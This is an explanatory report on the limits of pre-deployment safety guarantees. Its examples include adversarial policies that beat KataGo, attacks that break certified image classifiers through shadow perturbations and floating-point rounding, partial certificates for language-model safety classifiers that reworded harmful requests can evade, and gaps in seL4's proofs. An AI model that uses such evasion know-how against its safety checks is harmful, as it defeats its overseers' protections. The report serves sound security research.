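# How far safety guarantees made before deployment hold against adversaries

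## What a safety guarantee says, and what an adversary does to it

A deployment guarantee is a developer's claim, made before a system is released, that the system will keep a stated safety property in use. The property may be that a program never writes outside its own memory, or that a language model gives no usable help with making a nerve agent. Lockmakers, designers of encryption standards and programmers of flight software have long made such claims, and developers of machine-learning systems now make them too. All the evidence for the claim dates from before the release. Afterwards, strangers have the system and choose its inputs, and some of them have a reason to make it fail.

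### The form of a guarantee

In full, a deployment guarantee has eight slots:

> System **S** keeps property **P**, in environment **E**, against attackers of class **A** with access **C** and attack budget **B**, with error at most **e**, until time **T**.

The environment includes the hardware, the surrounding software and the kind of use. The threat model describes the assumed attacker's class, goal, knowledge, access and budget. The budget may be money, time, queries or computation. A scope condition is anything that must hold for the guarantee to apply, and a trusted component is a part that engineers assume works and do not check.

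Suppose the maker of a bicycle lock claims that this model (S), closed around a steel stand (E), stays shut (P) against a thief (A) who has taken an identical lock apart at home (C) and has hand tools and five minutes (B). The claim allows at most one lock in a hundred to open (e) and lasts two years (T).

If the guarantee leaves out the tools and the five minutes, it becomes "stays shut against thieves", which anyone with an angle grinder can refute, although the lock hasn't changed. If it leaves out the steel stand, a buyer may chain the bicycle to a wooden fence and lose it with the lock still closed. P held, but the owner wanted to keep the bicycle. Without the access clause, nobody can tell whether the testers looked inside the lock, or how fast a thief who has done so could open it. Without the date, the claim still appears to apply after a picking tool for that model goes on sale.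 A buyer tends to read a missing condition as "any", while the maker, once a complaint arrives, reads it as "whatever we tested".

### Proof, statistical test, red-teaming

A proof covers every case within its statement, including cases nobody thought of. Cryptographers also prove statements about whole classes of attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that formal security definitions typically cover all attackers within a computational limit, such as those whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But a proof concerns a mathematical model of the system. The system can still fail, even though the theorem is true, if the chip departs from the model or the attacker does something the threat model left out.

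In a statistical test, the developer draws cases at random from a population, counts the failures and computes a bound on the failure rate. The bound rules out frequent failure in that population, but it doesn't rule out any particular failure, and it doesn't apply to cases from other populations. People use the word "certificate" for both proofs and statistical statements, as long as the limits are stated.

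In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find its failures before others do. One successful attack refutes the guarantee as worded. A month without one is harder to interpret, because the attempts are neither random nor independent and so cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. Such a month shows only that these testers, with their access and budget, did not find a failure.

In machine learning, defences with only experimental support have a poor record. FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, distinguished them from defences with a provable guarantee in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. In its view, defences had either been broken or had not yet been seriously attacked.

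### Average case and worst case

Suppose testers run 3,000 independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/3,000. The testers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. This is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound near 3/n after n trials without a failure. A guarantee is incomplete unless it states both the bound on the failure rate and the confidence level. The rule assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same population as later use, and an attacker's inputs meet neither condition.

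Two systems can both fail in 0.1% of ordinary uses, but in different ways. A *noisy* system has a 0.1% chance of failing on each attempt, independently, whatever the input. A *brittle* system always fails on 0.1% of inputs and never fails on the rest. Testers who sample fresh inputs from ordinary use cannot tell the two apart.

Against the noisy system, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and with 3,000 attempts the probability is 95%. Each further success takes another thousand attempts on average. Finding a first hole in the brittle system by blind search takes about as many attempts as a first success against the noisy one, but the attacker can then reuse the same input and succeed every time, as can anyone they send it to. The two systems have the same average-case safety but differ in worst-case safety, which is measured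 by the failure rate on the most damaging input within the scope. That rate is 0.1% for the noisy system and 100% for the brittle one.

Real attackers seldom search blindly. They usually apply optimisation pressure, which means searching repeatedly for whatever makes a system fail and using feedback from each attempt to guide the next. If every reply revealed which half of the remaining inputs contained the failure, an attacker would need about ten queries to find a one-in-a-thousand failure, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Most systems reveal less than that, but a failure rate measured on ordinary inputs still gives little idea of how many attempts a guided search will take.

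### The attacker knows the design

In the nineteenth century the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Keeping the design secret may slow an attacker down, but under Kerckhoffs's principle designers should not count on it, because designs leak and buyers take products apart. An owner can also replace a stolen key in a minute, but not a design that is in a million devices.

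An attacker who knows the defence and changes the attack to fit it is an adaptive attacker. The opposite is a static test, a fixed set of attacks that stays the same whatever the defence. Static tests are cheap and easy to compare, and Nasr and colleagues object to them for a simple reason: defeating one fixed attack is usually straightforward. (Their own adaptive attacks on language-model defences belong to a later section.)

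An experiment in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) shows how much it matters to adapt an attack to the defence. The experiment trained six defences for reinforcement learning agents and tested each against 432 attackers of one type with different settings. The strongest 5% of attackers, about 22 for each defence, overlapped little across the six defences. A tester who tunes an attack on one defence and reuses it on another may therefore report that the second defence is robust when the attack was only poorly suited to it.

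Software agents now do some of this adapting. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), coding agents wrote attacks and defences for a simulated car and a simulated walking robot over eight generations. By the fifth and sixth generations of the walking-robot run, the attackers had begun targeting the new defence itself. There was only one run for each robot, so this example doesn't show how often such attacks occur.

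A guarantee also needs to state what access the attacker has. A white-box attacker can read everything inside a model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, which may include the model's scores or only its final answer. Researchers differ on how to treat the attacker's budget. Nasr and colleagues grant the attacker ample computation because they want to know whether a defence works at all, and they decline to call a defence secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in a day. Others treat the resources an attack requires as the result worth measuring, as in several of the Go experiments.

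### Superhuman Go programs and their weak opponents

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, far better than any human. It had a strong record and no formal guarantee, but Go looked like a game where strength should carry over to the worst case, because Go is a contest with few legal moves and KataGo had learned by playing against itself, an equally strong opponent.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. They assumed what they called gray-box access, meaning the attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot read its parameters. The adversary played repeatedly against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with old, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. It learned only from its own moves and, when looking ahead, used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's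 replies.

The adversary first won by getting KataGo, playing without any look-ahead search, to pass too soon and lose on the scoring rules. This worked in 99.9% of games, and training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The team then added a rule that forbade such passes, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. When they repeated the training against the patched program, the new adversary learned a different attack. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, after training with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed just one move before the capture, so it was useless as a warning.

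The adversary did not need to play Go well to win. Tony Wang, a novice player and one of the researchers, beat the same adversary convincingly, as the project's page *Human games* records. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine stones, a head start with which a human professional would practically never lose. People had used KataGo as a sparring partner and analysis tool since 2019, which amounts to a large average-case test, but to the researchers' knowledge nobody had exploited the flaw before.

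KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested defences more thoroughly. They wanted a program that makes no blunders a human would avoid, takes a lot of computation to train an adversary against, and can overcome its weaknesses by searching longer. They examined KataGo's continued training on ring positions, put a program through nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a design that relates distant parts of the board more directly. Newly trained adversaries beat all three defences. In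 the table, "visits" measure how much KataGo searches before each move. A few dozen are enough to make recent versions superhuman.

| Program attacked | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's wins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | original ring attack | 10,000,000 | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023 | retrained | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
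| KataGo, December 2023 | retrained | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | retrained | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Program after nine rounds | ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision-transformer program | retrained | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defence worked only against the adversary that KataGo had trained against. Retraining that adversary, using 8% of the computation that the defence had used, raised its win rate from 0% back to 92% with only a slight variant of its old strategy. To a human, the two variants look alike and are equally easy to counter.

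The defences did make attacks harder, though. After the nine rounds, a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. It used under 5% as much computation as the defended program. More search also helped the December 2023 network. *Beyond the Board*, the team's plain-language account, reports that the adversary for that network won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could make an attack impractical. The obstacle is finding enough attacks to train on. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

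A static test of the same weakness gives a better result. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed transformer layers into a conventional network and played 30 games from each of 24 openings in which the ring was already on the board. Losses to the original adversary fell from 70% to 24%. The new network reads rings better, but nobody retrained the adversary against it, so the 24% does not estimate how often an adaptive attacker would win.

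KataGo has since moved to transformers. *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger play with fewer misreadings in complicated fights, which is again average-case evidence. Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost 0–3 to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017, told a livestream audience in August 2026 that people can now beat the best programs by playing like a fool. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he said that people had found the weakness by pitting very weak programs against strong ones, and that it works even when the machine gets a nine-stone handicap. His remark came without game records, though it matches what the Go expert had done.

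KataGo is much harder to beat in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start, according to 凤凰网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), which cites the Korean news agency Yonhap.

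## An image classifier with a proved safe radius

Unlike KataGo, some image classifiers have a proved guarantee against adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered so slightly that people see no difference, but a neural network gives them another label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved that a method called randomised smoothing gives an image a safe radius within which no alteration can change the label. Others had proposed smoothing earlier, with looser bounds.

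The radius is a Euclidean distance. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers from 0 to 1, three for each pixel. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers.

### Voting under noise

The procedure needs an ordinary classifier, the *base classifier*, preferably one trained on noisy images.

1. Make many copies of the input and add random Gaussian noise of width σ to every number in every copy.
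2. Let the base classifier label each copy. The most common label, A, is the answer of the *smoothed classifier*.
3. To certify that answer, guess A from a first batch of 100 copies. Then count how often A comes up among 100,000 fresh copies, and compute from the count a lower bound pA on the true probability of A, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If pA is above one half, issue a certificate with the radius below. Otherwise abstain.

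> R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, turns a share into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 because 99% of a bell curve lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its centre. A pA of 0.99 requires about 99,100 of the 100,000 votes. With σ = 0.5, R is then 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The proof assumes only that the base classifier answers A on at least 99% of the noisy copies of the original image. These copies form a cloud around the image, and an attacker who alters the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud by d. Cohen and colleagues looked for the classifier that meets the 99% condition and answers A least often after the move. It makes all its errors on the side towards which the attacker moves, beyond a flat boundary 2.33σ from the original. Its share of A after the move is Φ(2.33 − d/σ), and every other classifier that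 meets the condition keeps at least as large a share. A move of 0.5 cuts this worst-case share from 99% to 91%, a move of 1.0 cuts it to 63%, and a move of 1.16 cuts it to one half.

The proof covers every altered image inside the radius, so it applies whatever method the attacker uses, including one not yet invented. The attacker may also read all the parameters. In the terms of the eight slots, the attack budget B is a distance, with no limit on money, time or queries, and the error e is the 0.1% chance that the vote count misled the certifier. A better proof cannot enlarge the radius without more information about the classifier, because the worst-case classifier changes its answer just beyond R.

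The certificate applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, which takes infinitely many votes. A deployed system takes a limited number of votes and abstains when the result is close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can therefore force frequent abstentions with a change slightly smaller than R. This doesn't produce a wrong label, but a system that needs an answer may still fail.

### How large the radius is

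A radius of 1.16 covers an attack that changes all 150,528 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to 1.16/√150,528, or 0.003. That is about three quarters of one brightness level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The radius also covers an attack that changes a single colour value all the way from 0 to 1, which is a distance of 1. Two such changes make a distance of √2, or 1.41, which is outside the certificate. The noise used in the vote is far larger than the radius. With σ = 0.5, its typical length is about 194, some 170 times as large.

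A better classifier gets a larger radius only up to a limit set by the number of copies and the noise level. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the true rate of other labels could still be 6.9/100,000, by the reasoning behind the rule of three applied at 99.9% confidence. So pA is at most 0.99993, and R cannot exceed about 1.9 at σ = 0.5. Certifying a radius of 2.5 at the same noise level would take about 24 million votes, even with a perfect classifier. More noise raises the limit but obscures the image. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, ordinary accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) eases this trade-off by choosing the noise level for each input, but its proof holds only where the chosen level is constant throughout the certified region.

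### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least r. It allows for the worst change to each image within that radius, but it averages over images like those in the test set.

Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single network to recognise a picture at any noise level. Their largest model took 1 minute 41 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph on one graphics processor. A rival method that first cleans up noisy copies of the photograph with an image generator took up to 52 minutes.

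In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built a network whose layers never increase the distance between two inputs, so the gap between the top score and the next one gives a radius directly, without voting or sampling error. The method reduces accuracy. When trained for a radius of 1, their network of two billion parameters correctly labels only 41.0% of unaltered ImageNet photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports the highest figures in the table, but on ImageNet its method still trails those that use image generators.

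| Work | Test images | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | ImageNet | – | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | ImageNet | – | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | ImageNet | – | – | 22.4% | – |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | CIFAR-10 | 73.4% | 61.4% | 39.2% | – |
| *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures*, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 78.2% | 40.5% | – |

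Results have improved since 2019, but at a radius of 1.0, slightly smaller than the one in the worked example, about half of the ImageNet photographs still get a wrong label or a certificate that doesn't reach that radius.

### Changes that the radius does not cover

An attacker with a camera, a printer or an image editor has no reason to keep the Euclidean distance small. Raising every value of the photograph by one brightness level, which nobody would notice, moves it by 1.52, more than the certified radius of 1.16. A sticker of 10 by 10 pixels covers only 0.2% of the photograph, but moves it by 8.7 if it changes each value under it by half the range. Rotating the photograph by a few degrees changes a large share of its values. These changes won't necessarily fool the classifier, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that they won't.

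*Position* (2025), an essay on the gap between certified robustness and security, describes the guarantee as covering additive changes, meaning numbers added to the pixel values. Researchers have extended smoothing to other changes, and *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists versions for rotation, translation and more general transformations of a picture's content. For each version, someone must still describe the family of changes in advance.

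### Large certificates for wrong labels

A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same for every image within the radius, whether or not that label is correct. On a test set, the researcher knows the right answers and can leave misclassified images out of the certified accuracy. An operator sees only the image that arrives. If an attacker has already altered it, the certificate covers the images around the altered one, and the operator has no original to compare it with.

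In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) built images to exploit this. Their "Shadow Attack" makes a change that is large in Euclidean distance but smooth and nearly equal across the three colours, so that it looks like light and shade. The attack searches for a change that makes the base classifier give the same wrong label to a whole batch of noisy copies, because agreement among the copies produces a large radius. In one ImageNet example, the original photograph had a certified radius of 0.13 and the altered one, which was wrongly labelled, had 0.24. The less restricted of two versions of the attack found a wrongly labelled image in every case where the smoothed classifier gave an answer. The version limited to lightening and darkening succeeded in 98.5% of cases.

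| Test images | Noise σ | Mean radius, unaltered | Mean radius, altered and mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the false certificates had larger radii than the genuine ones at every noise level. On ImageNet, their radii were smaller at the two higher noise levels, perhaps partly because the attack tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels to save computation. A radius of 0.38 or 0.64 is still well within the range of genuine certificates, so an operator could not filter out the attacks by rejecting small radii.

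The weakness extends beyond smoothing. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CROWN-IBP, which certifies a network by computing how far a small input change can spread through its layers. At its larger setting, which lets every pixel value change by up to 8/255, the smaller networks correctly labelled and certified about 28% of natural images on average. They mislabelled and certified about 33% of the attack images. The theorem held in all these cases, as Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge, but the operator was wrong to infer a correct label from a large radius.

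A published radius can even help the attacker, because it shows the minimum distance to a failure. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses this information. The attack found the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%.

### Arithmetic and other broken assumptions

The attacks described so far stay outside the certified radius or misuse the certificate. Other attacks have changed the label inside a certified radius, which the theorem rules out. They work because the program that computes the certificate doesn't match the mathematics. The guarantee assumes that the program's arithmetic is correct, just as proofs about ordinary software can assume that the compiler or the chip is correct.

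The theorem uses real numbers, whereas a computer rounds every result to one of a finite set of values. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for adversarial examples in the sliver between the true radius and a radius that rounding had made slightly too large. One altered image of a handwritten digit lay 333.6087764918924 from the original, against a certified radius of 333.6087764918925. (Pixel values ran from 0 to 255 in that test.) The search succeeded at very different rates:

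- Against simple linear classifiers of handwritten digits, it succeeded on up to 23.24% of test images, depending on the pair of digits. When the researchers also allowed for rounding in the measured distance, the figure fell to 0.16% at most.
- Against a small neural network and a verifier that should never certify too much, it succeeded on 15.83% of the images attacked.
- Against randomised smoothing, it succeeded on up to 21.11% of images with 100 votes and the extreme noise level of σ = 7. With 10,000 votes the rate was between 0.05% and 4.79%, depending on σ.

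The smoothing figures are the weakest evidence of the three, because the experiment did not separate rounding errors from sampling errors caused by the small number of votes. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius does not reliably fix the problem, since rounding errors can accumulate to any size. Jin and colleagues instead computed upper and lower limits for every intermediate result and certified only the lower limit of the radius. This reduced the attack's success rate against random linear classifiers to zero. In 2022 they knew of no certified classifier in deployment.

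Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, found a deeper problem, which is that the results a computer can reach by adding noise to a stored number depend on that number. A base classifier can therefore test whether a noisy value could have come from a particular original. The proof depends on the overlap between the possible noisy copies of two similar images, and in rounded arithmetic that overlap can almost vanish. For a typical small colour image, the researchers could find another that differed by at most 2/255 in any value, yet a noisy copy of the first had at most about a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the second.

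Voráček and Hein used this to build a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, although each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The adversary here is the manufacturer, and they compare the case to the diesel scandal, in which carmakers programmed engines to recognise the emissions test. A company that knew an agency's test images could obtain excellent certificates for them and ship a classifier that behaves ordinarily on all other images.

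Their repair draws the noise as whole numbers and needs only a source of fair coin tosses. With it, each CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82. Certified accuracy hardly changed for the ordinary classifiers they tested, so the flaw matters mainly when somebody builds a classifier to exploit it.

Well-meant engineering can break the theorem as well. Some systems discard noisy copies on which the base classifier is unsure, and hold the vote among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, showed that the usual formula then gives radii that are too large. Suppose that the filter discards nine copies in ten and that label A wins nine-tenths of the remaining votes. Its share looks like 0.9, but only 0.09 of all the copies both passed the filter and got label A. The proof controls the second number. With the runner-up's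 share pB included, the general formula is:

> R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

If there are two labels and σ = 0.5, the shares among the copies that were kept (0.9 and 0.1) give a radius of 0.64. The shares among all copies (0.09 and 0.01) give 0.25, and only this radius is sound. Khilji and colleagues built a simple case where the usual formula certifies 0.19 although the label changes at a distance of 0.10. They also found verified label changes inside the radii computed this way for a released method, AuditVotes. The certifier can correct the error without extra runs of the model by counting the discarded copies in the total.

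### Certificates for safety classifiers

Safety classifiers check requests to a language model, or its answers, and block those they classify as harmful. AI companies that deploy these classifiers rely on red-teaming for evidence that they work. Proofs like the certificates for image classifiers are hard to extend to them because text has no obvious equivalent of a small Euclidean distance. A sentence's meaning can reverse when one word changes, yet survive a complete paraphrase.

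*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) gives certificates for regions in the space of a safety classifier's last hidden states. The last hidden state is a long list of numbers that this kind of classifier computes from a text. A small final part, the classification head, computes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a score between 0 and 1. The system blocks the text if the score is above a threshold.

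The researchers defined harm by running 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and drawing a box around the resulting points. They then checked whether the head would block every point in the box. Since the score always rises with the weighted sum, it is lowest at the corner that takes the lower limit of each number with a positive weight and the upper limit of each number with a negative weight. If the head blocks that corner, it blocks the entire box. The check is exact and takes one pass through the numbers.

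Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and none passed. They found counterexamples at both thresholds they tried, whether they used one box or several smaller ones. The counterexamples are points in the hidden space that nobody can convert back into text, and some may correspond to no text at all. But the researchers also found toxic texts in the construction set with scores as low as 0.002 to 0.070, far below the thresholds. A single box around all the points fails if it contains even one such text, so the single-box failure mostly reflects ordinary mistakes that a plain test would also reveal.

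They also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the toxic points and calculated the share of the fitted probability above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced missed harm against false alarms, this certified share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its share to 100%, but the classifier then blocked about 59% of harmless test texts. These shares are averages over a fitted distribution, so a 90% share doesn't mean that 90% of deliberate attacks will fail.

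The certificates also cover only the head. The much larger network that turns text into hidden states is trusted without proof, and the attacker controls its input. The certificate doesn't cover a harmful request reworded so that it falls outside the region, much as the image certificate can fail to cover a one-level change in brightness. Even without an attacker, a region can miss most toxic texts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three classifiers, the single box contained only 23% of the toxic texts that the researchers had held back from its construction.

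The method defines harm only by the examples in its construction set, so harms missing from that set get no certificate. Kezins and colleagues used examples of toxic language but none of weapons misuse, privacy violations or encouragement of self-harm, so they could not draw regions for those harms and the theorem did not cover them. Adding examples would create new regions, but only for the kinds of harm somebody had thought to collect.

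## Software proved correct: the seL4 kernel and 123 open-source libraries

Engineers can write down exactly what a sorting program should do, whereas nobody can write down exactly which pictures show a dog. A proof about a sorting program can therefore cover every possible input, rather than only small changes to one example.

The proof needs a specification, written in formal logic, of what the program must do, and a model of what each machine instruction does to the processor and its memory. The theorem is that the program, when run on the model, always meets the specification. A small program called a proof checker confirms every step of the proof, so it doesn't matter who wrote it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, called writing such proofs one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof they invent.

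The checker cannot detect a wrong specification. Suppose an engineer requires only that the numbers in a sorting program's output never decrease. A program that throws its input away and returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the proof that it does is valid. The engineer forgot to add that the output must contain the same numbers as the input.

### seL4, from specification to binary

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine and keeps other programs apart. seL4 is a very small kernel, and its developers completed the first proof of its C code in 2009. seL4's developers now describe a chain of theorems:

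1. *Security.* The specification prevents an application from changing data without authorisation, from interfering with other applications' access to resources, and from learning their information without authorisation.
2. *Functional correctness.* The C code does what the specification describes and nothing else.
3. *Binary correctness.* The machine code that the compiler produced does what the C code does, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

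Together, the three theorems prove that the security properties hold for the instructions the processor runs. They also rule out whole classes of programming error, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Attackers have long used such errors to take over machines.

The first proof of the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify 8,700 lines of C, according to Kleppmann. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a working day for each line of code.

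The theorems apply only to certain processors and build settings. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 does not guarantee a verified kernel. Even a verified kernel isolates programs only if the system's designer configures it properly. If the designer gives two programs write access to each other's memory, the kernel will correctly let each one overwrite the other.

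### What the seL4 proof takes on trust

The seL4 developers publish their assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. The first four rows of the table list trusted components, as this report uses the term.

| Left out of the proof | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Hand-written assembly code | About 340 lines on Arm processors, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct |
| Hardware | The chip behaves as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
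| Management of caches and address translation | The code and the chip handle both correctly, with no effect on what the kernel does |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines load the kernel and put it into a correct starting state |
| The kernel's own use of virtual memory | The developers thought of every necessary condition, which the checker cannot confirm |
| Direct memory access | Devices that can write to memory without the processor are absent or behave properly |
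| Information channels | The model includes every way in which information can flow (the developers know that it doesn't) |

An attacker can get round a correct kernel through direct memory access, which lets some devices, such as network cards, write to memory on their own. If the attacker controls the driver, the program that operates the card, the card can overwrite the kernel, even if the kernel's code was correct when the machine started. The developers therefore say that the drivers for such devices must be verified too.

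The developers' own record closely matches the table. In more than 15 years of testing and use, they report no functional-correctness defects in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code. Over the same period, they found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. They also found defects in configurations without a proof, such as the one for several processor cores. The record counts defects, not attacks, so it shows where an attacker could have found a defect to exploit but not how often attacks succeeded.

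### Leaks through timing

The last row of the table matters most to an attacker who wants to read a secret. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small memory that it can read much faster than main memory. Programs that run on the same processor often share a cache.

Suppose a program holds a secret key and looks up a different table entry for each digit. Each lookup pushes other data out of the cache. A spy program on the same machine repeatedly reads its own data and times each read. A slow read shows which part of the cache the first program has just used, which is a clue to the digit. This kind of leak is called a side channel. Even at one bit per second, it would reveal a 256-bit key in under five minutes.

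The spy read only its own memory, and every operation returned the result the kernel's specification requires. The specification doesn't cover how long a read takes, so the functional theorem holds even though the key leaks.

Processors also predict which instructions will come next, run them early and discard the results if the prediction was wrong. The discarded work can still leave traces in the cache, which an attacker can detect by timing memory accesses. Researchers published an attack called Meltdown in January 2018. It used such traces to let ordinary programs read kernel memory on many Intel processors, even if the kernel's code had no flaws.

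seL4 does have a proof of confidentiality, but it covers only channels that exist in the model. Slides from NICTA (2013), the Australian research institute behind seL4, give the limits next to the theorem: it doesn't cover timing channels, and it requires direct memory access to be off. The gap resembles the one that rounding errors open in image certificates.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

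The seL4 record comes from the kernel's own developers. For an outside test, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several computers keep a shared record and have to agree on it even when messages arrive late or a machine fails. The researchers reviewed the code and tested it, and found 16 bugs:

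- Eleven were in the layer that connects the verified code to the operating system, for example to send messages or store data on disk.
- Three were in the specifications.
- Two were in the verification tools.
- None were in the proved protocol code.

These bugs could crash servers, give clients wrong results or make the verification worthless. IronFleet's specification, for instance, doesn't guarantee that each request takes effect exactly once. If the first reply gets lost and the client sends the request again, the system may carry it out twice and still satisfy the theorem. Three research prototypes are too few to give a failure rate for verified software in general, but their bugs suggest that the borders between verified and unverified code are worth testing. The team built a tool to test those borders, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

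### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Few projects can spend half a day on each line of code. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which its model Claude had produced in a project with the verification company Theorem. (A library is code that other programs reuse, for example to read a file format.)

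The project started from fuzz tests, which are small programs that each pass an input to a library. Testers run them on huge numbers of random or altered inputs to see whether any cause a crash. Claude turned these tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each of 239 test programs exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testers could never try them all.

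OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the work produced about 180 million lines of proof, or about 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions. Anthropic said that the work took a few weeks. That is much faster than the work on seL4, but the seL4 theorem is stronger. seL4's code does exactly what its specification requires, whereas a library that never crashes may still give a wrong answer.

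Claude couldn't prove the theorem for code that violated it. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where Claude changed the code, the proof applies only to the patched version, so anyone running the old version still has the bug.

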